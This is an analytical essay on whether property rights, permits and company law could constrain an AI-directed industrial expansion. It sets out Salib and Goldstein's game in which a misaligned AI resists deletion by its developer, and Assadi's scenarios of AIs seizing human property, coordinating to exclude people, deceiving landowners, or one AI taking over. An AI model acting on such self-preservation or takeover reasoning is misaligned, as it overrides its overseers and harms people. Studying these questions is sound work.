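# Could property law and land rights limit an industrial expansion run by AI?

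## What an AI-directed expansion would need from the law

In an AI-directed industrial expansion, AI systems would plan and run production, and machines would increasingly build more machines. Published estimates of such an expansion deal mostly with its speed and with physical inputs such as energy and minerals. It would also need land for factories, mines and power plants, permission from public bodies to build them, and legally recognised companies to own them. Landowners, communities and governments can currently withhold these things or set terms for them, which gives them some control over the growth of any industry. How much control they would have over an industry growing much faster than any before it is disputed.

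Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divide the expansion into stages. At first, AI systems direct people who still do the physical work. A worker wears a phone with a camera and a microphone, gets advice in real time, and works in a factory that an AI system has reorganised. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output, through better workers, better-run firms and an influx of office staff into manual jobs. Robots then take over the manual work and robot factories build more robot factories, with the number of robots doubling every one to a few years at first. A network of plants would do the copying, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to be able to copy itself. The last and most speculative stage is nanotechnology,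 in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that robots matter so much to the argument because, until now, anyone who accumulated machines eventually ran short of people to work them.

The robot factories would need the most from the law, because a network of plants that copies itself needs new land, power and permits for each copy. AI-directed workers can raise output in buildings that already have owners and permits.

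### One project and its permissions

Suppose a firm lets AI systems run its planning, purchasing and construction, and they choose a dry valley in Utah for a robot factory. They also plan to build a gas-fired power plant thirty miles away and a transmission line connecting the two. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) lists the approvals for a data centre under the heading "No single agency approves a data center". A factory with its own power plant would have to deal with most of the same offices.

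| What the firm needs | Who can refuse it or set terms | Body of law |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the two sites | The present owners | Property law |
| Rights to minerals and water | Mineral owners, holders of water rights, the state water office | Property law and regulation |
| A route for the line | Every landowner along thirty miles, and the state | Property law and regulation |
| Zoning and building permits | The county or city | Land-use regulation |
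| Air, water and other environmental permits | State agencies, and federal agencies for some designs | Land-use regulation |
| A company able to hold all of this | The state that registers the company | Company law |

Property law determines who can exclude others from land and things. Land-use regulation determines which uses of land public authorities allow, and company law determines who can own land and act on it.

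### Property law

Title is ownership of land or goods that the law recognises and the owner can enforce in court. If a rancher holds title to the valley floor, she can have the firm's excavators removed from it, even if the firm could earn far more from the land than she does. In the United States, one person can own the surface and another the minerals beneath it, so even if the firm buys her ranch, it may have to buy the gravel or gas under it separately.

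Water requires separate rights and approvals, as a project in Utah shows. Stratos is a planned data-centre campus with its own power plant, in a project area of 40,000 acres in Box Elder County. According to the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project*, the developers are buying existing water rights from the ranchers and farmers whose land they are acquiring. The state must also approve a change in how the owner uses the water. The developers applied for this approval in March 2026, withdrew the application on 6 May, and applied again in October. KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application* reports that five environmental groups then challenged the new application.

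Ownership can be strong or weak depending on who wants the property. The standard account is Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone else may take or damage the thing by paying a sum that a court or official sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. (Inalienability covers things that the holder may not sell even to a willing buyer.) In Calabresi and Melamed's example of a house, a property rule applies when a neighbour wants to buy it, so the owner can turn down every offer. When the government wants the house for a public purpose, a liability rule applies and the owner gets the official value.

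The government's power in that example is eminent domain, which the British call compulsory purchase. It allows the government to take private land for public use if it pays compensation. Legislatures often give this power to utilities as well. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution limits it by providing that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause and Eminent Domain*). In the Utah project, eminent domain matters most for the transmission line. If one rancher refuses to sell, a factory can go on another ranch, but a line needs a continuous strip of land, so one farmer who refuses can block it. A utility with eminent domain can go to court to acquire the strip and pay compensation for it.

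Neighbours who sell no land also have a claim. Nuisance is the legal wrong of unreasonably interfering with a neighbour's use of land. In a leading American case, *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, landowners near Albany sued over dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant that had cost more than $45 million. The trial court found a nuisance and put the lasting damage to their properties at $185,000, less than half a percent of that investment. New York's established rule would have given the landowners an injunction, a court order that in this case meant closing the plant. Judge Bergan (1970), writing for the majority of the state's highest court, instead granted an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages. The plant could then operate as before.

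The older rule had been much harder on industry. Bergan recounts a case in which a pulp mill, an investment of more than a million dollars, had polluted a stream above a farm. The court granted an injunction even though the farmer was losing only about $100 a year. In the terms that Calabresi and Melamed introduced two years after *Boomer*, the farmer was protected by a property rule, and the landowners near Albany only by a liability rule. Judge Jasen dissented in *Boomer* on this point. He accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong", and argued that earlier courts had let polluters pay and carry on only where the public benefited from the work, whereas the cement company was polluting for private gain. His objection, which the majority rejected, would apply equally to an AI-run factory whose output went mainly into more factories.

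### Land-use regulation

A firm with perfect title to the valley floor still cannot build on it however it likes. Land-use regulation, the public rules on what can be built where, includes zoning, permits and environmental review.

The firm would first need the county's approval. According to the Utah Legislature, a project that fits the existing zoning generally goes through an administrative review, usually without a hearing. If the land must be rezoned, the local government has to decide, and the planning commission must hold a public hearing first. The difference matters a lot to the firm, because officials applying fixed standards have little room to refuse a building that meets them, while anyone can try to sway a vote on rezoning. AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from a contractors' trade association, also lists conditional use permits, which a local government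 can grant with terms attached, and reviews of traffic, noise, drainage and landscaping.

The state agencies have their own thresholds. The power plant will need an air permit if it emits five tons a year of any common pollutant covered by air-quality law, a level a large gas plant would easily exceed. The public gets at least thirty days to comment on the draft permit. Some projects must also measure existing air quality at the site before construction, which can add about a year. Stormwater rules generally apply to projects that disturb an acre or more of ground. Many of these reviews run at the same time, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations.

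States hold most of the authority over where power plants and transmission lines go, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Some projects need federal approval. A nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a new interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and anything on federal land needs the consent of the agency that manages it. The firm can therefore reduce the number of approvals it needs by changing its plans. Some data-centre developers have told regulators or the press that building their own generation is quicker than waiting for the grid, because it avoids certain reviews that apply to utilities. AI systems that could compare thousands of sites and designs against the permit rules would presumably be good at finding plans that need fewer approvals.

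### Company law

An AI-directed expansion needs a legal person to sign its deeds and hold its permits. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue. Cornell Law School's *legal person* lists these powers and applies the term to both human beings and business organisations. If the Utah firm is a corporation, it can hold the deed to the valley in its own name, and the deed remains valid when its managers leave. The AI system that chose the valley cannot hold the deed, because no US law makes it a legal person. *Legal Personhood*, a Cambridge University Press survey, treats humans and corporations as the classical categories and lists AI systems, animals and natural objects among the emerging ones.

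The firm would probably set up several companies. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a US company form whose owners, called members, set most of its internal rules by agreement. The firm might form one LLC to own the transmission line, with the parent company as its only member. A landowner who won damages over the line would then ordinarily have a claim against that LLC and not against the factory. Forming an LLC takes little more than a filing and a fee, so this is the easiest permission on the list to get, at least while the company has human owners behind it.

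### Four meanings of "constrain"

The claim that the law would constrain an AI-directed expansion could mean that the law would stop it, slow it, steer it to other places, or make the builder pay. The Congressional Research Service draws a similar distinction when it describes electricity supply as a possible limit on where data centres are built, how quickly, and at what cost.

The pulp mill injunction is a clear case of the law stopping industry, but it stopped only one mill on one stream. A refusal ends the whole expansion only if the builder has nowhere else to go, or if everyone else refuses too. Otherwise it redirects the expansion to another place. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that local bans on robots would move construction to the next state, which would collect the gains. Box Elder County has since banned large data centres, according to KSL's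 *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*, but builders can still try the rest of the state. The ban may not bind Stratos either, since a state body, the Military Installation Development Authority, controls land use inside the project area.

The year of air monitoring is an example of a requirement that slows expansion, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast the industry is growing. A cement company building a plant to last for decades can absorb the wait. In an industry that doubles every year, a builder that loses a year ends up with half the capacity it would otherwise have had. If every new factory had to wait, each round of copying would be delayed and the doubling time would lengthen, unless builders applied well ahead for sites they did not yet need. Governments can also shorten the wait. *EPA plan would let work start on data centers,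 power plants* (Guillén, 2026) reported a federal proposal in May 2026 to let developers build the parts of a plant that emit nothing before they have their air permit.

*Boomer* is the model for making the builder pay. The cement company kept its plant and paid its neighbours a sum that was trivial beside its investment. The four meanings overlap somewhat, because a payment can be large enough to change what a firm builds, and a price that no firm can afford amounts to a refusal. But they have very different consequences for the people who hold the rights. Landowners who can only collect a payment may become rich from the expansion without having any say in whether it happens, while a community that can only send it elsewhere keeps its valley but gives up the income.

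There are three main positions on whether property law would limit an industrial expansion run by AI. The first is that it would, because whoever runs the expansion would have to buy land and permissions from people who are free to refuse. The second is that owners would keep their rights but lose their influence as the economy came to depend less on anything they could withhold. The third is that governments would change the law or stop enforcing it once property rights obstructed growth they wanted.

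## The case that property law would hold

A landowner's refusal can stop an AI-run builder only if the builder respects her title. Courts and police enforce titles today, but AI systems that directed most of the world's factories and robots might become powerful enough to ignore them. Several writers argue that AIs would respect people's titles anyway, because the AIs would rely on the same property law when dealing with each other. Supporters of this argument treat AIs as actors with their own goals, and think it works even for AIs that care nothing about people.

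### One law for people and robots

Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want, and most chose weak, vulnerable ones. Experts at a workshop he attended were willing to live with powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson compared the question to choosing a country to move to, where an emigrant wants to prosper without fear of theft or violence and cares much less what values the inhabitants report in surveys. If she is moving there to retire, it hardly matters whether they need her skills, but they must still respect her savings.

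Hanson compares the position of people in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirement. People would have little work to offer and would live on what they owned. He expects their "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world, as long as the robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

Hanson does not explain why robots that broke this law against people would put themselves at risk. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a reason. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Anyone who wants to loot a minority must first recruit a majority without being found out, and each potential recruit risks punishment just for keeping quiet. If the plot succeeds anyway, the looters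 now belong to a smaller group that has successfully robbed a minority, so everyone expects the next plot to find recruits more easily. Many of the looters then have to worry about being in the next minority. These obstacles don't depend on human kindness, so they should also apply to machines. They disappear if one actor becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, but a large group of very powerful AIs would still have to worry about each other.

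Another LessWrong post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that people would in principle do far better with AIs that wanted them to be happy than with AIs that only traded with them. That is a reason to prefer the first kind, but it is not evidence about whether self-interested AIs would obey the law.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops the argument in more detail. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he proposed that AIs with consistent, lasting goals should be free to earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own, including land.

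His argument starts with the benefits of property. If nobody owned houses, people would have to go door to door each day looking for an empty one. A restaurant owner who keeps the profits will work harder on the restaurant than a manager whose salary never changes. Both benefits depend on people expecting ownership to last. If a powerful group takes everything from a weaker one, all other owners fear that they will be next. They work and invest less, so the looters find less to buy with what they took. Even a completely selfish group that could easily win the fight therefore has a reason not to start it.

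Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where he estimates that all property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He accepts that they refrain partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that seizing Alaskans' property would destroy trust in property rights everywhere else. He acknowledged to AXRP that this is a hypothetical case and not evidence. It cannot show how much of the restraint comes from fear of the consequences and how much from sympathy.

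Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' economic policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from the peasants, eliminated private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. According to the figures he gave AXRP, industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two-thirds, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their population. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

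Russia was also fighting a civil war and had just come out of a world war, so the policy cannot explain the whole collapse. The analogy also has a problem, which Filan raised in the interview. The Bolsheviks took property from people whose work they needed, and a peasant who expects to lose his grain can plant less. In an economy run by AIs, people who lived on rent would have no work to withhold, and taking their land would not directly reduce production.

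Assadi replied that the damage would come from the reaction of other AIs. He imagined a future with weak, medium and strong AIs, all doing useful work, alongside people who do none. The weak AIs can see that better models will one day make them obsolete too, leaving them with savings and no job. If the strong AIs establish that the useless can lose their property, the weak AIs will eventually lose theirs. The strongest AIs might have nothing to fear, but they could still suffer if the others stopped trusting that they could keep their earnings and went on strike or demanded higher pay.

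Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could also take the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that weak AIs facing this could wreck their own data centres first, leaving nothing to steal. Small models might also remain the best choice for simple, repetitive work, in which case anyone who destroyed them would have to build more. Both men agreed that how hard it will be to break valuable computers is an open question. The argument also assumes that most AIs expect to become obsolete. A generation of AIs that could never be improved on would have much less reason to protect owners who no longer work, and only the threat of a strike would deter it.

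Assadi wants AIs to own property for the same reason, since an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose when property law collapses. He applies this reasoning even to an AI that wants only to make paperclips, a standard example of a goal unrelated to human welfare. If such an AI could not overthrow everyone else alone, it might get more paperclips by working, investing and buying them than by joining a risky revolt. But no AI can own property yet, so the main condition of his argument is not met.

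### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein use game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) to reach a similar proposal. They start from the fact that an AI system is legally the property of the company that made it. The company can delete or reprogram the system at any time, and courts and police would support it. If the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people do not want, the company would do better to replace it with one that serves the company's goals more fully. The AI cannot achieve its own goals if the company deletes it, so it has a reason to resist.

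They model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs get 1,000, humans get 1,000 | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | AIs get 3,000, humans get 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leads to a result that is worse for both. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do, and the same holds for humans. Both sides attack and end up with 2,000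 between them, instead of the 6,000 they would have had if they had ignored each other.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also consider a right not to be deleted, under which people could still make AIs work for them. In their example, AIs that obey get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get from fighting, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But this solution is fragile, because both sides must do better than their alternatives. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

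Rights to make contracts and own property work differently because they allow trade that benefits both sides. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either party could sue if the other failed to deliver. The AI would also need to own what it earned, since otherwise its owner could take the proceeds. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought.

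Even then, peace is not guaranteed. If one side expects an attack, it still does better to attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and argue that granting AIs legal rights would help both sides to expect cooperation.

The result also depends on trade lasting a very long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But heavy enough discounting would keep the total below 5,000 however many exchanges there were. The expected total would also never reach 5,000 if each exchange had more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last. The model keeps the prize for attacking fixed, but in a rapidly growing economy both that prize and the gains from trade would grow.

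### Whether AIs would still want human labour

Trade can continue only as long as people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein note that AIs might trade with people just for their resources, which would include land, but that this trade would last only until the resources had changed hands. Their argument for lasting peace therefore depends on human labour remaining valuable to AIs.

Proponents of this view think property law could hold even if AIs became better than people at every job, because AIs might still benefit from trading with people. Their example is a lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. Preparing her own tax return would take her half an hour and lose her $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, although the accountant takes twice as long. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI whose computing time was extremely valuable might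 hire people to maintain its servers instead of using that time to control robots.

This depends on what AIs are short of. If they are short of computer chips, they can employ people without worsening the shortage, because people don't need chips to live. But if they are short of energy, every worker uses some of the energy they need. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, the AIs' incentive would be to seize the world's power production and let people starve. This is a serious problem for applying their argument to an industrial expansion, which would compete with people for energy and probably for land.

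Assadi argues that property rights could hold even if human labour lost its value. He told the AXRP podcast that people could be "pure rentiers", living entirely on income from land, companies and other assets. In his view, AIs would leave those assets alone because seizing them could disrupt the capital markets that the AIs relied on. Property law could therefore protect landowners long after AIs had stopped hiring people, but only if the AIs saw seizing their land as a threat to AI-owned property.

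### Three alternatives to the existing system

Assadi accepts that AIs might abandon the existing property system if they had a better alternative. He considers three possibilities: one AI might own everything, AIs with superior coordination skills might recognise only each other's property, or all AIs might recognise each other's property and exclude people.

If a single AI became more powerful than everyone else combined, it would have no one to coordinate with. Assadi writes that an AI able to kill everyone by itself and develop nanotechnology in three days would have no selfish reason to respect property. How likely this is depends on how quickly AI improves. He draws on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. AIs that improve AI software can set off accelerating progress if r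 is greater than 1, but progress fizzles out if r is less than 1.

Assadi thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research, though he calls the available estimates extremely noisy. But much of the recent progress came from adding chips and data. In a sudden burst of self-improvement, AIs would have to use existing chips and produce all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of such a burst at only 5 to 10 percent. He told AXRP that property rights would not solve the problem if one did happen.

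Otherwise he expects AIs to overtake people gradually, one skill at a time, as computers had already done in arithmetic by the 1950s. AIs would then spend a long time working alongside people in companies governed by human law, and would have property of their own to protect by the time human labour became worthless. They would become more dependent on the human legal system if progress were slower. A rapid expansion of factories would not necessarily undermine this, as long as control of the factories was spread among many AIs with different interests, but it would leave less time for AIs to become part of that system.

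AIs might instead coordinate so well that they no longer needed property law, or at least no longer needed to include people in it. Assadi doubts that this would happen even among perfectly rational AIs. Each might have reasons to hide its strength, and none could easily commit itself to keeping a promise. Some have suggested that AIs could prove their intentions by sharing their source code, but neural networks are hard to understand even with access to their internals. AIs could also jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreements, but one of them might secretly give it a back door.

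He adds that a large difference in coordination skills does not normally lead to theft. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet it does not take his property. But a government more powerful than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, and there might be no such government above the most powerful AIs.

Filan suggested to Assadi that a better comparison might be how people treat animals. Assadi said on AXRP that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas people can understand offers from AIs. Pigs are a harder case, because fear that AIs might treat people the same way has not stopped people from killing pigs. Assadi replied that animals do not respect a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat people. But AIs would know that more advanced AIs were coming.

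### A property system without people

Perhaps the strongest objection to this view is that AIs might recognise only each other's property. Titles are entries in government records, and they matter only because someone powerful enforces them. If AIs became the most powerful group, they could keep their own records. They might cooperate with each other for the same reason that countries follow international law, which is that it often leaves them better off than war would. People would not be part of that agreement, so AIs could keep their own property secure without protecting anyone else's.

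The main reply is again that AIs would fear being excluded next, but this reply is weaker if there is an obvious line between people and AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that such a line would make it easier for AIs to expect each other's support in an attack on people. The line could also make the attack look like a special case, so that no AI would expect to be attacked next. The post recommends avoiding separate laws for people and robots, and suggests that a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations would blur the line.

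Assadi makes a similar argument. He sees no reason why conflicts would have to be between all people and all AIs rather than between mixed groups. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a conflict between people and AIs more likely by giving AIs a common cause. He also argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything, even when they were far more advanced. For example, some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule. The clearest exception he knows of is the British colonisation of Tasmania in the 19th century, where the technological gap was enormous and the two sides had never shared a legal system. The United States also removed the Cherokee from their land, which he considers irrational.

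These examples are more reassuring about extinction than about land rights. Assadi told AXRP that taking some of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, and AIs that wanted factory sites would not need to take everything. They might not even need to break the law. Owners already invest despite eminent domain, so AIs could probably use it without causing much alarm. The fear of being next is therefore a better reason to expect that owners will be compensated than that they will keep the right to refuse to sell.

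AIs might also persuade people to give up their property. A capable AI could write a contract that a landowner did not understand, or convince her to accept a deal that she would later regret. Assadi's reasoning suggests people would have some protection, because strong AIs could deceive weak ones in the same way. Weak AIs would therefore have an interest in courts that cancelled fraudulent contracts, and those courts could also benefit people. But an honest deal that turns out badly for the seller would not threaten anyone else's property, so other AIs would have no reason to prevent it.

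Developers could try to avoid all of these problems by training AIs to obey the law and treat people fairly. Assadi told AXRP that he expects this to be quite easy with the first AIs. But he expects the values of later AIs to drift, and he wants property rights to protect people once that happens. He estimated the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent even with those rights, and thought it might be twice as high without them.

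### Selling to AIs

Secure property rights would not ensure that people kept most of the land. Assadi told AXRP that AIs will probably end up controlling most property whatever people do, because they will earn higher wages and invest the money. People's share of total wealth could therefore shrink without any theft. Under his proposal, AIs could buy land in their own names, and might also be able to control it through companies.

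If the rancher in the Utah example sold her valley to an AI, the AI would have the same rights she had. It could build a factory there or refuse to sell to anyone, including people who wanted the land back.

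## The case that owners would keep their rights and lose their influence

On this view, owners would lose control of an AI-run economy even if courts honoured every title. They would sell or lease their land, or the economy would grow so much that what they owned hardly mattered. If the Utah rancher legally sold her valley and was paid in full, for example, the buyer would gain the power to refuse a factory there. This view challenges the hope that people could live as she then would, on income from what they own, and stay in charge because they own it.

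Supporters of this view point to the British landed aristocracy, which held much of the country's wealth and dominated its politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within about two centuries it had peacefully declined to a minor role in the economy and politics, even though aristocrats had seemed well placed to own the new factories, canals and railways, which needed a lot of capital.

### Why owning things now may not secure control later

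An industrial revolution changes what wealth consists of. Farmland had a fairly predictable yield, but landowners could not make more land. Factories were riskier, but they could earn much more, and a manufacturer could use the profits from one to build another. People who started with little could therefore overtake families who had owned land for centuries. In an AI-directed expansion, the most valuable assets might be AI systems, chips and robot factories, or something nobody can buy yet.

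The rancher could try to keep up by selling some land and investing in the whole economy. Index funds make this easy for large listed companies, but much of the growth might come from new private firms, whose shares outsiders often cannot buy. Some of these firms might not need outside investors, just as some early manufacturers borrowed enough for one factory and paid for the rest out of profits. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with the economist Philip Trammell, lists the privatisation of returns as something already concentrating wealth.

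Owners would also lose some of the gains from the assets they did hold, because they could not charge each user the most that user would pay. A feudal landlord could take nearly everything his tenants produced beyond what they needed to live, because he knew roughly what a field would yield and they had few alternatives. The rancher does not know what a robot factory would yield. If her valley is worth $50 million to the builder and she sells it for $10 million, the builder keeps the other $40 million and can invest it. Under present law that money would go to a company and its shareholders, but some of it might go to AIs if they could own property.

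Small losses like this compound. Suppose that in each round of growth the original owners permanently lose 1 percent of their current share of all wealth to newcomers. They have 99 percent of their starting share after one round, 98.01 percent after two, and 0.99ⁿ of it after n rounds.

| Leak per round | Rounds until the owners' share halves | Fraction of their original share left after 50 rounds |
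|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | About 69 | 61 percent |
| 5 percent | About 14 | 8 percent |
| 10 percent | About 7 | 0.5 percent |

A round is roughly the time newcomers need to become established owners, and faster growth would shorten it. If 10 percent of the owners' share leaked away each round, the share would halve in about seven rounds, which is 175 years if a round takes 25 years but only seven years if it takes one. If the economy doubled every round, the owners would still have about 61 times their original wealth after seven rounds, but slightly less than half their original share.

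The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that the original owners' share of wealth can only shrink. If they earned 30 percent a year and reinvested all of it while total wealth grew by 25 percent, their share would rise by 4 percent a year and double in about 18 years. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect something like this for a small group of investors. They argue that capital accumulation used to limit itself, because extra tools are worth little without workers to use them, and that full automation would remove that limit. They expect the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors to control nearly everything eventually.

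Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* gives another reason to expect less leakage. With machine intelligence, value would lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which their producers could own and control in a way that nobody can own workers. If these arguments hold, people who own AI companies would benefit much more than the rancher. She could keep her valley and still lose influence to the investors that Trammell and Patel describe.

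Owning shares in the right companies might not preserve an owner's influence either. Managers know far more about a business than its shareholders, who may have money in hundreds of companies and little reason to study any one of them. Shareholders can vote, but in practice this mostly protects them from the worst abuses. AI managers would probably widen the gap, since they could make decisions faster than people could review them. An owner might use her own AI to watch the managers, which would help if it were as capable as they are and reliably loyal to her, but those are strong assumptions.

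### What happened to the British aristocracy

The historical record supports only part of the analogy. Lindert (1986), in *Unequal English Wealth since 1670*, estimated English fortunes from probate records, which valued people's possessions when they died. He sampled records from four regions between 1670 and 1875, corrected for groups that the records over-represent, such as the elderly, and added estimates of real estate and debts. Land made up nearly half of households' net worth in the late 1600s, 18 percent by the 1870s, and less than 5 percent by the 1970s.

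Landownership remained highly concentrated throughout this decline. According to Evans, a historian of British landownership, 7,000 people owned more than 80 percent of the United Kingdom in 1873, when its population was 32 million. Lindert found landownership about as concentrated in the 1970s as a century earlier, but he thought this mattered less and less, and compared it to a few people owning all of Britain's oxen.

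But landowners did well out of industrialisation. Between 1740 and 1875, people with landed titles accumulated personal wealth, which excludes real estate, much faster than most of society. Only merchants, among whom Lindert includes financiers and industrialists, did as well or better. The price of land also rose relative to its rent, from about 18 years' rent in the late seventeenth century to about 30 in the middle of the nineteenth, mainly because real interest rates had fallen. Land's share of wealth shrank because other kinds of wealth grew faster, and landowners acquired some of those too.

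*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which uses all the available probate grants for hereditary peers, found that their average wealth did not fall during the farm depression, either in absolute terms or relative to other people's. Historians have often dated the aristocracy's decline to the 1870s, when cheap imported food began to push down farm rents. The peers' wealth began to decline seriously only with the Second World War, and the study attributes this more to postwar politics and taxation than to their dependence on land. From the 1980s, the value of their estates recovered to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to the wealth of others. The study leaves out wealth held in family settlements, so it probably understates how rich the families remained.

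Many of the lesser landowners stayed rich by moving their money out of land. Rothery, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, traced 250 landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire, who left an average of about £78,000 each in personal wealth outside family settlements. These settlements had often prevented the current holder of an estate from selling it, until Acts of Parliament in 1882 and 1890 allowed such sales and let the holder choose how to reinvest the proceeds. Around 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921, according to the usual estimate, which some historians dispute. Farmers who already rented the land bought most of the gentry estates that came up for sale. Rothery concludes that gentry wealth held up because families moved it into safer investments outside farming.

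This fits the idea that owners can keep their money while giving up control of land, but it is weak evidence for steady dilution. The aristocracy got richer during the century in which newcomers should have been eroding its position. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes much of the aristocracy's loss of political influence to the growth of new parties and restrictions on the House of Lords, which came while the peers were still rich. The decline was also slow, but British output was growing by only about 1 to 2 percent a year. At that rate, the economy doubles three to six times in two centuries. An industry that doubled every year would grow as much in three to six years, leaving landowners very little time to reinvest.

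### Why land might be different

The main objection to the dilution argument is that newcomers cannot create more land the way they can build more factories to compete with existing owners. If every new factory needs a site, growth should make existing sites more valuable.

The economist David Ricardo explained in the early nineteenth century how land comes to earn rent. Suppose a district has three equal areas of farmland. With the same labour and tools, the best area produces 100 tonnes of wheat, the middle one 80, and the worst 60. While some of the best land is still unused, nobody will pay rent for any of it. Once population growth forces farmers to use the middle area, they will pay up to 20 tonnes to farm the best one instead. When they need the worst area as well, they will pay up to 40 tonnes for the best area and 20 for the middle one.

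| Land in use | Rent on best land | Rent on middle land | Rent on worst land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only, with some to spare | 0 | – | – |
| Best and middle | 20 tonnes | 0 | – |
| All three | 40 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 0 |

The owner of the best land has done nothing to earn the extra 40 tonnes, which come out of the farmers' profits. This is why Ricardo described rent as "a portion of the profits previously obtained on the land" (quoted in *Main Concepts and Principles of Political Economy*, 2023). The worst land in use earns no rent because anyone who wants it can find more like it.

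The same reasoning applies to factory sites. If Utah has a hundred dry valleys as good as the rancher's and the builder needs ten, competition among the owners will keep her price close to what the land is worth for grazing. If her valley is next to a power line and has water rights, she can charge for its advantage over the next best site. If builders fill all the good valleys and have to build on mountainsides, even an ordinary valley will become expensive.

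Better technology can reverse this. Suppose all three areas are in use, producing 240 tonnes in total, and a new method doubles the yield of each. If the district still needs only 240 tonnes, the best area can produce 200 and part of the middle area can produce the other 40, so the worst area goes out of use. Total rent falls from 60 tonnes to 40, and each tonne is cheaper. Growth therefore enriches landowners when demand for land rises faster than people find ways to use less of it.

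Industrial Britain got around its shortage of land by using land overseas and burning coal. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021) quotes the historian Kenneth Pomeranz on how much more land it would otherwise have needed. Replacing the yarn made from imported American cotton with wool would have taken over 23 million acres of sheep pasture in 1830, more than all of Britain's crop and pasture land combined. Pomeranz also cites Anthony Wrigley's estimate that matching the energy from British coal in about 1815 would have taken another 15 million acres of forest.

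Even if rents rise, landowners' share of the economy might not. Suppose they receive 5 percent of all income and the economy grows tenfold. If rents grow fivefold, landowners are much richer but receive only 2.5 percent of the total. If rents grow twentyfold, they receive 10 percent. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is below 1, as when each machine needs its own plot and machines can't be stacked, a fixed input such as land receives a growing share of income as the other inputs multiply. If it is above 1, land's share shrinks. Landowners would therefore keep or increase their share only if builders found it hard to replace land with machines, taller buildings or better designs.

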